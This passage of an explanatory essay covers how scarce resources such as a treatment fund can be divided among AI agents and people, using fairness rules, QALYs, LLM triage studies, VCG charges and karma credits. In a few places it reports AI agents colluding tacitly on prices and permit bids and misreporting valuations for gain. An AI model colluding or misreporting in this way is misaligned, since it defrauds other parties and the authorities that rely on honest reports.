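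Self-play, in which every agent is a copy of the same model, has an uncertain effect. Copies can all make the same mistake, as in Anthropic's queue, but they can also all show the same restraint. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives a GovSim example in which agents receive a special prompt to work out how their roles overlap and whether the resource can be shared. In the first month, each of the five takes 10 tons, although none has proposed it. Agents from different companies might agree less readily, but they might also be less likely to rush for the same place at the same moment. Willis and colleagues mixed three models in their simulation of users, and the large groups still did badly.

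Most of the 2026 experiments also prevent agents from talking to each other. This is realistic for assistants that serve strangers on the same website, but less so for agents that share a workplace or a marketplace. Communication reduced overuse in GovSim and made price-fixing easier in Anthropic's games, so adding it could reduce or increase the harm to others. Experiments with sanctions or other institutions change agents' incentives as well as their information.

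The resources in these experiments are much simpler than real ones. Agents can calculate with a fish stock that reliably doubles every month, whereas a hospital's spare capacity depends on staff, illness and the weather. Like the theoretical models, the games measure overuse and can't detect the treatment fund's error of giving the units to the wrong patient. Testing for that error would require agents whose principals have different needs, and a fund that has to decide which of their claims to believe.

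## What counts as a fair or efficient allocation

Whether the treatment fund gives its 40 units to the wrong patient depends on how one measures welfare. The earlier calculations added up benefits, so 20 for four patients beat 8 for one. But the sum is only one defensible measure of global welfare, and a claim on the fund that lowers the sum can raise another measure. Saying that an agent "harms global welfare" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a measure.

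Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, describe welfare as a weighted average of individual benefits, with weights that a planner picks. They point out that even equal weights, as in a plain sum, are a value judgement, because they give people who gain more from a resource a stronger claim to it. Training a model only for accuracy also involves a value judgement. A school that uses a model to predict which students will pass an exam with extra help, and picks students on that basis, ignores how much passing would matter to each of them.

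The measure can also change which policy looks best. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, simulated people playing a prisoner's dilemma who could give up some of their own payoff to punish players who betrayed them or reward those who cooperated. Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward usually produced a higher total payoff, because punishing lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished. Someone who measured only cooperation would therefore often have chosen the policy with the lower total payoff.

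### Five rules for dividing ten units

Suppose a fund has 10 units to divide between A, who gains 3 from each unit, and B, who gains 1. Five common rules lead to four different results:

| Rule | Units for A and B | Benefits for A and B | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of benefits | 10 and 0 | 30 and 0 | 30 |
| Proportional fairness | 5 and 5 | 15 and 5 | 20 |
| Envy-freeness | 5 and 5 | 15 and 5 | 20 |
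| Max-min | 2.5 and 7.5 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 15 |
| Priority by need, if B is sicker | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 10 |

Under the sum rule, A gets everything, because each unit benefits A three times as much as it would benefit B. The max-min rule makes the worst-off party's benefit as large as possible. Here that means equal benefits, so B gets three times as many units as A.

Proportional fairness maximises the product of the benefits. If A gets a units, the product is 3a(10 − a), which is largest when a is 5. Equivalently, switching to any other division would not bring total percentage gains larger than the total percentage losses. Moving a unit from B to A would raise A's benefit by 20 per cent and lower B's by the same percentage. Starting from the max-min division, the same move would raise A's benefit by 40 per cent and lower B's by only 13 per cent.

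A division is envy-free if no party would benefit more from another's share than from its own. Both parties want as many units as they can get, so only an equal split of the units is envy-free. The max-min division is not envy-free, because A would benefit more from B's 7.5 units, even though A and B benefit equally from the shares they have.

Priority by need ranks people by how badly off they are, regardless of how much they would gain. A less strict version adds up everyone's benefits but gives more weight to benefits for worse-off people. With these numbers, A still gets everything if the weight on B's benefits is below 3, and B gets everything if it is above 3.

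Which lie helps a party also depends on the rule. Under the sum rule, B's agent can get all 10 units for B by claiming a benefit of 4 per unit. Under max-min, A's agent can raise A's share from 2.5 units to 5 by understating A's benefit as only 1 per unit. Neither lie works under proportional fairness, because multiplying all of one party's benefits by the same number doesn't change the division. But A's agent could still raise A's share to 7 units by claiming that the first 4 do nothing for A. Priority by need rewards exaggerating illness, as the liver-transplant scandals showed.

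### How much fairness can cost

The price of fairness is the fraction of the highest possible total that is lost under a fair rule. In the example, the loss is a third under proportional fairness and half under max-min fairness. Unlike the price of anarchy, this is a loss a planner chooses to accept.

Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis introduced the term in 2011 and proved that, with n parties, the loss is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

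| Parties | Largest loss, proportional fairness | Largest loss, max-min |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers the limit for two parties under proportional fairness to 6.7 per cent. The example's losses of a third and a half are far larger because these limits apply only when the most each party could get is the same. A could get 30 from the fund, but B could never get more than 10.

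Sometimes rescaling can make the assumption true. If the numbers represent only how each party ranks its own options, they can be divided by that party's best result. Each unit is then worth 0.1 to both A and B, and every division has a total of 1, so choosing a fair one doesn't reduce the total. But if the numbers are years of life, rescaling would hide that A gains three years for every one that B gains. *Tight Bounds* gives flight delays and company profits as other cases where rescaling isn't legitimate.

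The manuscript also derives limits for parties with unequal best results. For best results of 30 and 10, proportional fairness can reduce the total benefit by at most a third, so the example is the worst case for those values. For any two parties, the loss can approach but not exceed half when one has much more to gain than the other. Proportional fairness always leaves each of two parties with at least half of its best possible benefit.

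The loss of half under max-min also depends on what the rule equalises. Bertsimas and his co-authors equalise the fraction of its best result that each party gets. In this example, each party would get half of its best result, giving benefits of 15 and 5 and a loss of only a third.

These limits describe the worst case, and real losses can be much smaller. *Tight Bounds* cites 2014 work by John Dickerson and colleagues, who found that the price of fairness was low in a standard model of kidney exchange, in which patients with incompatible donors swap donors.

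### One claim, judged by different rules

Standards of fairness and efficiency can lead to very different conclusions about how much of the treatment fund patient A should get. Suppose A's treatment works only if A receives all 40 units. On a health scale from 0 to 100, A starts at 10 and the other four patients each start at 50.

| Rule | If A would gain 8 | If A would gain 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of benefits | Treat the four | Treat A |
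| Max-min, applied to gains | Treat the four | Treat the four |
| Envy-freeness | Treat the four | Treat the four |
| Max-min, applied to final health | Treat A | Treat A |
| Sickest first | Treat A | Treat A |

When max-min is applied to gains, someone gains nothing either way, so the usual tie-break is to compare the next-worst-off patient. This favors treating the four, which leaves one patient without a gain instead of four. Envy-freeness also favors treating the four, because A has no use for another patient's 10 units, whereas any of the four could use A's 40. Proportional fairness doesn't settle the choice, because the product of gains is zero either way, unless the fund can divide something, such as the chances in a lottery.

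Applying max-min to final health reverses the result. Treating A, the worst-off patient, raises A's health from 10 to 18, while treating the four leaves it at 10. Under this rule, A's claim should be granted even though it lowers the sum by 12. An instruction to protect global welfare therefore wouldn't settle whether A's agent should file the claim.

A pointless appeal or an unused restaurant booking leaves some people worse off and nobody better off, so it counts as a loss whichever standard of fairness or efficiency we choose.

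### The dispute over adding benefits across patients

Health services often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which let planners compare very different treatments. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. In 1985 the economist Alan Williams estimated that a QALY cost about £750 through hip replacement and £14,000 through hospital dialysis. By the sum rule, money spent on dialysis would do almost 19 times as much good if it went to hip replacements instead. But dialysis keeps people alive, whereas a new hip mostly relieves pain and disability.

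The philosopher John Harris objected in 1987 that maximising quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) penalises people for being old or already ill. Suppose a treatment would give each of two patients ten more years, but one has a disability that reduces the quality of each year to 0.7. Saving that patient counts as 7 QALYs, compared with 10 for the other, so the disability becomes a reason to let the patient die. Harris held that people who want to go on living have an equal claim to be saved, however long or healthy their remaining life.

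*Tight Bounds* describes a similar problem in allocating donor kidneys. In 2021, 43,617 patients joined the waiting list, but surgeons performed only 25,490 transplants. A policy that aims only to maximise total quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) may pass over patients from groups that tend to gain fewer of those years.

The best argument for adding benefits is that people would choose to do so before they knew who would be ill. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the highest average benefit. A person with a one in five chance of being each of the fund's five patients would expect a gain of 1.6 if the fund treats A, who would benefit by 8, and a gain of 4 if it treats the other four patients. John Rawls replied that people in this position would protect themselves against the worst outcome. He also objected that adding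 benefits treats society like a single person, who can accept a loss now for a larger gain later, even though in society one person bears the loss and another gets the gain.

Some health authorities still add up the benefits but adjust how they count them. The US Institute for Clinical and Economic Review also publishes a total that counts every added year of life at full value, which resolves the objection about disability but not the one about age. In 2022 NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, began multiplying QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for the most severe conditions. A weight of 1.7 would raise A's benefit from 8 to 13.6, still less than the 20 for the other four, so A would need a weight of more than 2.5 to come first.

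A fund that treats A faces the same trade-off whether or not it does the calculation, because it still turns four people away. But the calculation can't show how much extra weight A's worse health deserves.

### Testing AI on a doctor's last appointment

If a fund or clinic lets an AI system decide who gets treatment, the system's choices will reflect some weighting of these considerations, even if nobody specified one. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), Isaac Kohane, a physician at Harvard Medical School, tested this with a scenario in which a doctor has one free slot tomorrow and two patients who need it. He drew 200 pairs from a set of invented patients and decided whom to see first in each pair. Three models then each decided the same 200 cases three times.

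He measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If each judge picks the first patient half the time, a kappa of 0.2 means they agree on 60 per cent of pairs.

| Average agreement with Kohane (kappa) | GPT-4o | Gemini Advanced | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Easy pairs | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
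| Hard pairs | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| All pairs, after seeing 100 of his decisions | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| All pairs, told to go by QALYs gained | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that all the models did well on straightforward cases, but values between 0.22 and 0.34 are low. Examples of Kohane's decisions helped only GPT-4o. The results are hard to interpret because no second doctor took the test. Doctors often disagree about such cases, and a colleague of Kohane's might not have scored much higher on the hard pairs.

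Without the instruction about QALYs, GPT-4o's three sets of answers agreed with one another slightly less than they would by chance. With it, they were identical but had little in common with Kohane's. Waiting one more day rarely changes how long or how well a patient lives, so QALYs were a poor guide to this decision. An AI allocator can therefore apply a measure consistently even when it doesn't suit the decision.

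Models do much better when people agree on a measure. In a test described by Healthcare Dive, a language model chose between pairs of patients who already had an official urgency level. It picked the more urgent patient in 8,940 of 10,000 pairs, and made almost no mistakes when one case was immediate and the other was not urgent. This tested whether the model could recognise urgency, while Kohane's hard pairs also required judging how much urgency should count.

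### One model's priorities, applied to everyone

Newer models give much more consistent answers, which creates a different problem. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, including Kohane, gave 12 models and 25 US doctors 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. The dilemmas involved conflicts among four values: respecting the patient's wishes, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice, here meaning a fair balance between individual and public goods.

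In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of the doctors chose the same option. Each model answered every case ten times, and a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in about 82 per cent of cases. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the doctors. They usually mentioned arguments for both options before choosing, and they recommended one option about 99 per cent of the time even when the instructions let them decline to choose.

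Chandak and colleagues then estimated how much each value weighed in the choices. Eight of the 12 models were within the range of individual doctors. The other four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave the patient's wishes a weight of 6 to 13 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the doctors as a group. These weights are rough because they depend on which values each option is labelled as serving. When other doctors relabelled the options, the top value changed for half of the models.

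Each model's consistency is the more reliable finding, and it affects allocation. When doctors split 55 to 45 over a kind of case, patients who lose out with one doctor may succeed with another, but if every clinic used the same model, the same side would win almost every time. The 12 models differed from one another about as much as the doctors did, but that variety doesn't help a patient whose hospital has only one of them.

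An AI system's advice can also depend on who instructs it. Harvard Magazine describes a case Kohane presented in which GPT-4 considered whether a short boy should receive growth hormone. The model recommended treatment when asked to answer as a specialist in children's hormones, and gave scientific grounds for refusing it when asked to answer as an insurer. Neither answer was a neutral judgement about allocation, so a fund that takes advice from an AI system needs to know whose interests the system's instructions favour.

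### Asking models to divide goods fairly

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2024 on problems that people had solved in an earlier study. They illustrate the conflicts with three items and two people. The first person values the items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

- The highest total is 120: the first person gets items 1 and 3, worth 80, and the second gets item 2, worth 40.
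- The worst-off person does best with benefits of 45 and 65, when the first person gets only item 1.
- Exact equality is possible at 35 each, but only if nobody gets item 2.

People often chose the division with the smallest gap between benefits. The models rarely did unless it was also envy-free, and when the instructions didn't ask for fairness, they mostly maximised the total benefit. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could pick from a list of divisions, they consistently preferred the more equal one. They may already have favoured equal divisions but failed to find them without a list. Choosing a less equal division isn't always a mistake, since in the three-item example both people are better off with 45 and 65 than with 35 each.

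*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) sets a longer task, in which a model distributes resources among smaller models with different abilities. After each round, it receives one score for return on investment and another for fairness. The fairness score is based on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same amount. Using both scores is sensible because the Gini coefficient doesn't measure how much recipients get. It is 0 whether they each get a benefit of 7.5 or a benefit of 1.

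A debate between models might correct one-sided judgements. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents argue for three rounds over how to divide three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and operating slots among eight patients. One agent could consult texts on an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's theory of justice. The other was either given no special instructions or told to favour patients by age, race, sex or social status. The researchers ran 600 debates with the open models Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

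Chaki and colleagues conclude that debate can produce a fairer allocation than either agent would reach alone. Their main results don't establish this, because the researchers scored the two agents' final proposals separately, and what patients received would have depended on which proposal the hospital adopted. When the first agent followed Rawls and faced a biased opponent, its final proposal met 59 per cent of the worst-off patient's needs on average, while the opponent's met 6 per cent.

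Agents told to follow a particular theory didn't reliably score best on that theory's own measure. Against an opponent with no special instructions, the Rawlsian agent met 67 per cent of the worst-off patient's needs, while an agent told to prioritise disadvantaged people met 74 per cent. That second agent also beat the utilitarian agent on expected survival, which is the utilitarian measure. One reason may be that the scoring counts a need as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource, so spreading supplies thinly earns a high score.

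The survival figures look wrong. The patients' chances of survival were drawn evenly between 0 and 1, so eight patients should score about 4 on average even with every need met, but the reported averages run from 4.3 to 5.5. The study provides better evidence that an ethical label is a poor guide to an agent's allocations than it does about which label works best.

### Training agents to share

Designers can build a fairness rule into training through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. If the reward is the group's total benefit, agents may learn to give the whole resource to whoever uses it best, as in the 30 and 0 division. Researchers have tried several alternatives.

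In 2019 Jiechuan Jiang and Zongqing Lu gave each agent a reward of (m/c)/(ε + |u/m − 1|), where u is the agent's own average benefit so far, m is the average across all agents, c is a scaling constant, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The reward rises when the group does better and when the agent's own benefit is closer to the average, so an agent far ahead of the others can gain by taking less. Jiang and Lu measured inequality with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the benefits divided by their mean. For two agents, it is 1 if their benefits are 30 and 0, 0.5 if they are 15 and 5, and 0 if both are 7.5. In a simulated job-scheduling task, their agents shared a resource much more evenly than selfish agents did and still kept it in use most of the time.

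In 2021, Matthieu Zimmer and colleagues trained agents to maximise sums of benefits that give more weight to the worse-off, and tested them on tasks including traffic light control. A small change in the weights can greatly change which division is best. In the ten-unit example, the best division gives the parties benefits of 30 and 0 until the better-off party's benefit counts for less than a third as much as the other's, and then it jumps to 7.5 each.

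In 2025, Ashwin Kumar and William Yeoh studied a set-up closer to the treatment fund. Agents estimate how much they would benefit from a resource, and a central allocator decides who gets it. One of their methods learns separate estimates for benefit and fairness, so an operator can change the balance between them without retraining. They measure fairness over many rounds. If A gets all 10 units one week and B gets all 10 the next, their average weekly benefits are 15 and 5, the same as if they had split the units equally each week.

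Agents can harvest a large total and share it equally while still damaging the resource. In 2017 Julien Pérolat and colleagues trained agents to gather apples that grew back more slowly when few were left nearby. They measured the total harvest, how equally the agents shared it, how long the supply lasted and how often agents forced one another out of the game. When the layout let some agents keep others away from a patch of apples, the patch could last longer, but the harvest became less equal.

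All these methods rely on a designer who sets every agent's rewards. The treatment fund cannot set the rewards of patients' own agents. It can only change what those agents gain from a claim, for example by charging for the harm the claim does to others.

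## Charging each agent for the cost it puts on others

The treatment fund can change what a selfish agent does without changing its goals, by charging A for whatever a claim costs the other patients. A's agent will then file only when A gains more than the others lose. Economists call this a Pigouvian charge, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed it in the same 1920 book as his example of the two roads. The charge is easy to calculate when the harm is known. Most of the difficulty is in measuring the harm and in dealing with what happens when some people can pay more easily than others.

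### The right toll for two roads

When x drivers use Pigou's narrow road, each spends x/1,000 minutes on it and adds a total of x/1,000 minutes to the other drivers' trips, so the Pigouvian toll is worth x/1,000 minutes. Each driver's time and toll on the narrow road then add up to 2x/1,000 minutes, which equals the 1 minute on the wide road when x = 500. This split minimizes total travel time, which falls from 1,000 driver-minutes to 750.

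The toll alone leaves no driver better off. Those on the narrow road spend half a minute travelling and pay a toll equivalent to another half minute, while those on the wide road still take a minute. The entire gain of 250 driver-minutes goes into toll revenue, so drivers benefit only if they get the money back in some form. An equal refund would be worth a quarter of a minute to each driver.

The toll doesn't have to be exact. If the authority sets it at the equivalent of 0.4 or 0.6 minutes instead of 0.5, total travel time is 760 minutes, so drivers still save 240 of the possible 250.

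Without a refund, a charge can leave agents worse off than the overuse it prevents. In the server example, four agents each took 4 units and earned 16, although they would have earned 25 each by taking 2.5. When each takes 2.5, one more unit taken by any agent costs the other three a total of 7.5. A charge of 7.5 per unit makes each agent take 2.5, but each then pays 18.75 and keeps only 6.25. Refunding the money brings each agent back to 25. Each agent's refund should depend only on what the other three paid, because an agent that gets back part of its own payment is in effect charged less.

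Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2024) point out in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* that a Pigouvian charge requires an authority that can price the harm fairly accurately and make agents pay it. A road authority can measure delays, but the harm from A's claim is whatever the other patients would have gained, and the fund has to rely on what those patients say.

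### Setting the charge from what others report

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, named after the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973, gets the missing information from the parties themselves:

1. Each party reports how much it would benefit from each possible allocation.
2. The fund chooses the allocation with the highest total of reported benefits.
3. Each party pays what its presence costs the rest, which is the most the others could have gained without it minus what they gain with it there.

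If A reports a benefit of 25, the fund gives A all 40 units. The four other patients would have gained a total of 20 without A and now gain nothing, so A pays 20 and is 5 better off. If A reports 8, the fund treats the other four and nobody pays. In effect, A's agent is offered the 40 units at a price of 20, which it should accept when the benefit is 25 and decline when it is 8.

The four sometimes pay too. Suppose A would gain 18. The fund treats the four, but without any one of them it would have treated A, because the other three would gain only 15. Each of the four therefore reduces the remaining parties' total gain from 18 to 15, and pays the difference of 3.

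A's agent has no reason to lie:

| A's true benefit | A's report | Outcome | A's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | Fund treats the four | 0 |
| 8 | 25 | A gets 40 units and pays 20 | −12 |
| 25 | 25 | A gets 40 units and pays 20 | 5 |
| 25 | 8 | Fund treats the four | 0 |
| 25 | 100 | A gets 40 units and pays 20 | 5 |

The false report that reduced the patients' total benefit by 12 now costs A 12. Under this charge, a party's net gain is its own true benefit, plus the benefits the others report for the chosen allocation, minus the most the others could have had without that party. The party's report can't change the last amount, so it does best when the sum of the first two is as high as possible. If it reports honestly, the fund chooses the allocation that maximizes that sum. A's net gain of 5 is also the total benefit with A's claim minus the total without it, the same subtraction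 that designers use in difference rewards for training agents.

### Collusion, false names and the ability to pay

The argument for honesty covers one party acting alone. Suppose A would gain 25, and patient B, one of the four, claims a benefit of 11 instead of 5. The four now have a reported total of 26, so the fund treats them. But B has to pay 10 for a treatment worth 5, because the others could have had 25 without B and now have 15. If B and patient C agree to claim 20 each, however, the fund treats all four and charges nobody. Removing either one wouldn't change the result, because the other's false 20 and the remaining two patients' 5 each add up to 30, which is still more than A's 25. The true total benefit is then 20, instead of the 25 from treating A.

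AI agents may reach such agreements without anyone planning them. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* (Zai and Berry, 2026) cites a growing literature in which agents that learn independently come to collude tacitly. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing games did so within a few rounds.

One party can also get the effect of collusion by posing as several. Suppose the four patients belong to a clinic that files a single claim for all 40 units, with a benefit of 20, and loses to A's claim of 25. If the clinic registers as two clinics that each claim 20 units with a benefit of 30, it wins all 40 units and pays nothing. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara proved in 2004 that no auction for combinations of items can prevent this and still always choose the best allocation. An agent can open accounts much faster than a clinic can register, so the fund would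 need to check who is behind each claim.

Finding the best allocation can take too much computation. If 50 claimants want different combinations of beds, drugs and appointments, there are about a million billion possible sets of winners. To work out the charges, the fund then has to repeat the search once for each winner, leaving that winner out. Good software avoids checking every set, but it still can't solve the hardest cases in a practical amount of time. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen showed that using a shortcut to find a nearly best allocation can let claimants gain by lying again.

 

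For a health fund, the most serious problem is the ability to pay, because the mechanism compares how much money is offered rather than how much each patient would benefit. If A would gain 25 but can afford only 10, A's agent can't offer the 20 that the claim costs, and the fund treats the four. A rich patient who would gain 8 could outbid all of them. Giving the units to whoever will pay most produces the highest total benefit only if a given sum of money is worth the same to everyone.

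### Whether language models report honestly

A rule that rewards honest bidding helps only if agents recognise that it does. For a single item, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism becomes a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding below the item's value can't lower the price the winner pays, but it can lose the bidder the item. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of the plans OpenAI's GPT-4o made for such auctions nevertheless included bidding low, about the same share as in auctions where the winner pays its own bid and bidding low makes sense. Its bids averaged between 82 and 88 per cent of the item's value under every auction rule tested.

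If all agents bid low by the same proportion, the option with the greatest true benefit still wins. If only A's agent bids low, A can lose when it should win. For example, if the agent reports 82 per cent of A's true benefit, it reports a benefit of 25 as 20.5, which still beats the four patients' 20, but it reports a benefit of 24 as 19.7, which loses.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested rules that assign participants to places without any payment, with more encouraging results. Rules under which nobody can gain by lying worked even better with language-model agents than with people. Under rules where lying could help them, the agents misreported thoroughly. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the auction result, since GPT-4o is an old model and auctions encourage habits that matching does not, such as leaving a profit margin. A fund would still be wise to test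 its own rule on current agents before relying on the proof.

### Charges for agents that learn

Most agents act repeatedly, and a choice now can harm others later. Ng and colleagues extend the mechanism to this case. In each round, every agent reports how much it values each possible combination of actions, the mechanism chooses the combination with the highest total, and each agent pays the value the others lose from its presence in that round. An agent's valuation has to include the rewards it expects later, minus the charges it expects to pay for them.

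An agent's charge can include the cost it puts on agents who arrive later. In one example, a factory can make only two units of a product, one per round. Two agents are waiting and value a unit at 100 and 80. A third, who values it at 60, will arrive in the second round. The first two get the units, in either order, and each pays 60, because the third would have gotten a unit if either of them had been absent.

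However, the agents must calculate the values they report in the same way. Suppose two agents want a treasure that only one of them can get, worth 100 to the first and 90 to the second. If the first subtracts the 90 it expects to pay and reports 10, while the second reports the full 90, the second gets the treasure even though the first values it more.

Ng and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an agent's best choice if the others are honest and everyone knows how the environment works. They concede that honesty is harder to guarantee when agents are learning and have to estimate how the environment works. They also concede that nobody can impose the mechanism on agents outside a platform built for it, and that social controls fail if one agent's welfare outweighs everyone else's.

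Their simulation of two oil refineries shows how a charge can cut pollution and how agents can undermine a market. Each refinery earns 20 cents a litre, and one pollutes twice as much as the other for the same output. With no charge, both run at full capacity and emit about 303,000 tons of greenhouse gas a day. A charge of $190 a ton, equal to the estimated harm from each ton, cuts emissions by more than 90 per cent because pollution rises steeply near full capacity.

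The authority could instead cap emissions at 15,000 tons a day and auction permits in five lots, each by the second-price rule. Ng and colleagues compared refineries that bid the full value of each lot with refineries that learned how to bid by trial and error:

| How the refineries bid | Average price of a permit |
|---|---|
| Full value of each lot | About $750 |
| Learned, to raise their own profit | $100 |
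| Learned, to raise their joint profit | $0 |
| Learned, to raise their own profit and lower the rival's | About $550 |

The agents that paid nothing never communicated and saw only how many permits each of them held. Their collusion isn't surprising, because they were rewarded for joint profit. The $100 price is more worrying, because those agents were supposed to compete. The cap still limited pollution in every case, but the public lost revenue, and an authority that used the auction price to measure a permit's value would have been badly misled.

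### A subsidy for a polluting agent

An authority can pay agents to avoid harm instead of charging them for causing it. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) simulated an agent that wanted only to reach a goal quickly. The agent could move fast and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that delayed it but cleaned up some of the pollution. The pollution harmed a second party, which could offer the agent a fixed payment for each detour.

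Without the payment, the agent learned to move fast almost all the time, and pollution built up. Adding the payment led the agent to learn to take detours early on, which reduced the final pollution and raised the two parties' combined welfare. The payment had this effect even though it was a crude incentive that did not vary with the level of pollution.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because Helou set the payment to cover what the agent lost by taking the detour, and in practice the payer would have to discover that amount. Helou proposes finding it by trial and error. If moving fast is worth 10 to the agent and the detour is worth 7, the payer can raise and lower its offer until it finds that 3 is just enough. Helou proves that this method shrinks the average welfare loss towards zero over time. The proof assumes that the agent learns to take the best option under whatever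 offer it gets. An agent that refused 3 in the hope of getting 5 later would violate that assumption.

A subsidy and a charge can have the same effect on an agent's choice, but they differ in who pays. If the treatment fund paid people not to file weak claims, it would soon receive many more offers to withhold such claims in exchange for money.

### Bargaining without an authority

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties can solve the problem themselves if it is clear who holds the right to the resource and bargaining takes no effort. If A owns the 40 units and would gain 8 from them, the four patients can buy them for between 8 and 20. If the four own the units and A would gain 25, A can buy them for between 20 and 25. Either way, the units go to the side that gains more from them, and ownership decides only who pays. Cap-and-trade schemes apply the same idea by issuing a fixed number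 of permits that their holders can sell.

Bargaining becomes harder as more parties have to agree. In the second case, A needs all 40 units, so each of the four can hold out for a better price. If three have sold for 5 each, A would pay the last one up to 10. But if all four ask for 7, the total of 28 is more than the treatment is worth and there is no deal. In the first case, each patient would prefer the others to buy from A first. Once three have bought 10 units each, the last 10 are useless to A, and the fourth patient can have them for almost nothing. If everyone waits to be that patient, A keeps the units.

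AI agents could make the negotiation much faster. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes hypothetical personal assistants that pay one another in a special currency to give way, and Christoffersen's *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting* studies formal contracts between learning agents. Faster negotiation and enforceable contracts don't remove the reason to hold out or to misstate what the units are worth.

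Even two parties can fail to agree for the latter reason. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain which is higher, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money. For example, suppose A owns the units and the four bargain as one buyer. Under a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism that Ng and colleagues describe, the buyer pays 8 and A receives 20, so somebody else has to supply the other 12.

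### Credits that money can't buy

Charges and bargains both favour people with more money. In *Fair Money*, Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis (2024) argue that congestion charges systematically disadvantage people on lower incomes. They propose karma as an alternative, a credit that users earn by giving way and spend by going first, and that nobody can buy.

*Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (2019) describes a simple version for two cars that meet at a junction. Each bids some of its credits, and the higher bidder goes first and pays its bid to the other. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) sets out rules for larger groups. Everyone can start with the same number of credits, and nobody can bid more than they hold. If there is room for ten users, the ten highest bidders get in, and each pays the lowest winning bid. The system then shares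 out the credits it has collected, so the total never changes.

Suppose two cars have 9 credits each, and the one in a hurry bids 6 against the other's 2. It goes first and pays 6. If every car then gets 3 credits from the payments at all junctions, the first car has 6 and the second has 12. This gives the second car an advantage when it is in a hurry.

*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) simulated 200 agents that each had 1,000 such encounters. Going first was usually worth 1 to an agent but occasionally 10. When the agents gave enough weight to the future, they saved credits for urgent trips, and the total benefit came close to what an all-knowing planner could achieve. The benefits were also spread much more equally than under the planner, which considered only urgency.

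Agents that ignored the future bid all their credits. When winners paid losers directly, one agent at a time ended up with all the credits, and contests among the others were effectively decided at random. Sharing the payments among all agents prevented this and gave better results no matter how much agents valued the future, but it requires a central system to keep the accounts.

People manage reasonably well with karma too. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) recruited 400 people online to play 50 rounds in groups of 20. In each round, random pairs bid for a resource that was sometimes worth five or nine times as much to a player as usual. Compared with tossing a coin, always giving the resource to the player who valued it more would have raised the average score by a third or a half. About 90 per cent of players scored higher than they would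 have with a coin toss, and most of the rest had stopped bidding actively. Players' main mistake was bidding too much when little was at stake. Food banks in the United States already use a similar system, in which they bid "shares" for donated food and get the spent shares back at the end of each day.

Karma gives everyone the same credits, so a bid shows how urgent a need is compared with that user's other needs, not with anyone else's. This limits its use in health care, where a patient who is always very ill can't outbid one who is occasionally ill. A patient who will need the treatment fund only once has no reason to save credits, so every such patient would bid all of them, and the bids wouldn't show whose need was more urgent. Karma would suit clinics that apply to the fund every month better than it would suit their patients.

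### When AI agents bid the credits

Software could avoid the mistakes people make. *Learning Bidding Strategies for Karma Economies in Realistic Traffic Settings* trained agents to bid for travellers in a detailed traffic simulation, and travel outcomes were fairer than with money tolls. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Karma Bidding Strategies*, agents learned to bid close to an equilibrium. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) proves a similar result for a method that adjusts bids as it learns what credits are worth. When everyone uses this method, bids stabilize, and in a large group nobody can gain much by switching to another.

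These agents learn to bid well, but not necessarily honestly. *To Spend or to Gain* points out that even a second-price rule gives agents a reason to exaggerate, because losing bidders gain credits. If the winner pays the loser's bid to the loser, an agent that expects to lose can bid 5 instead of 2 and collect 3 more credits. Elokda and colleagues argue that honesty isn't essential, since their simulated agents bid strategically and still came close to the best total.

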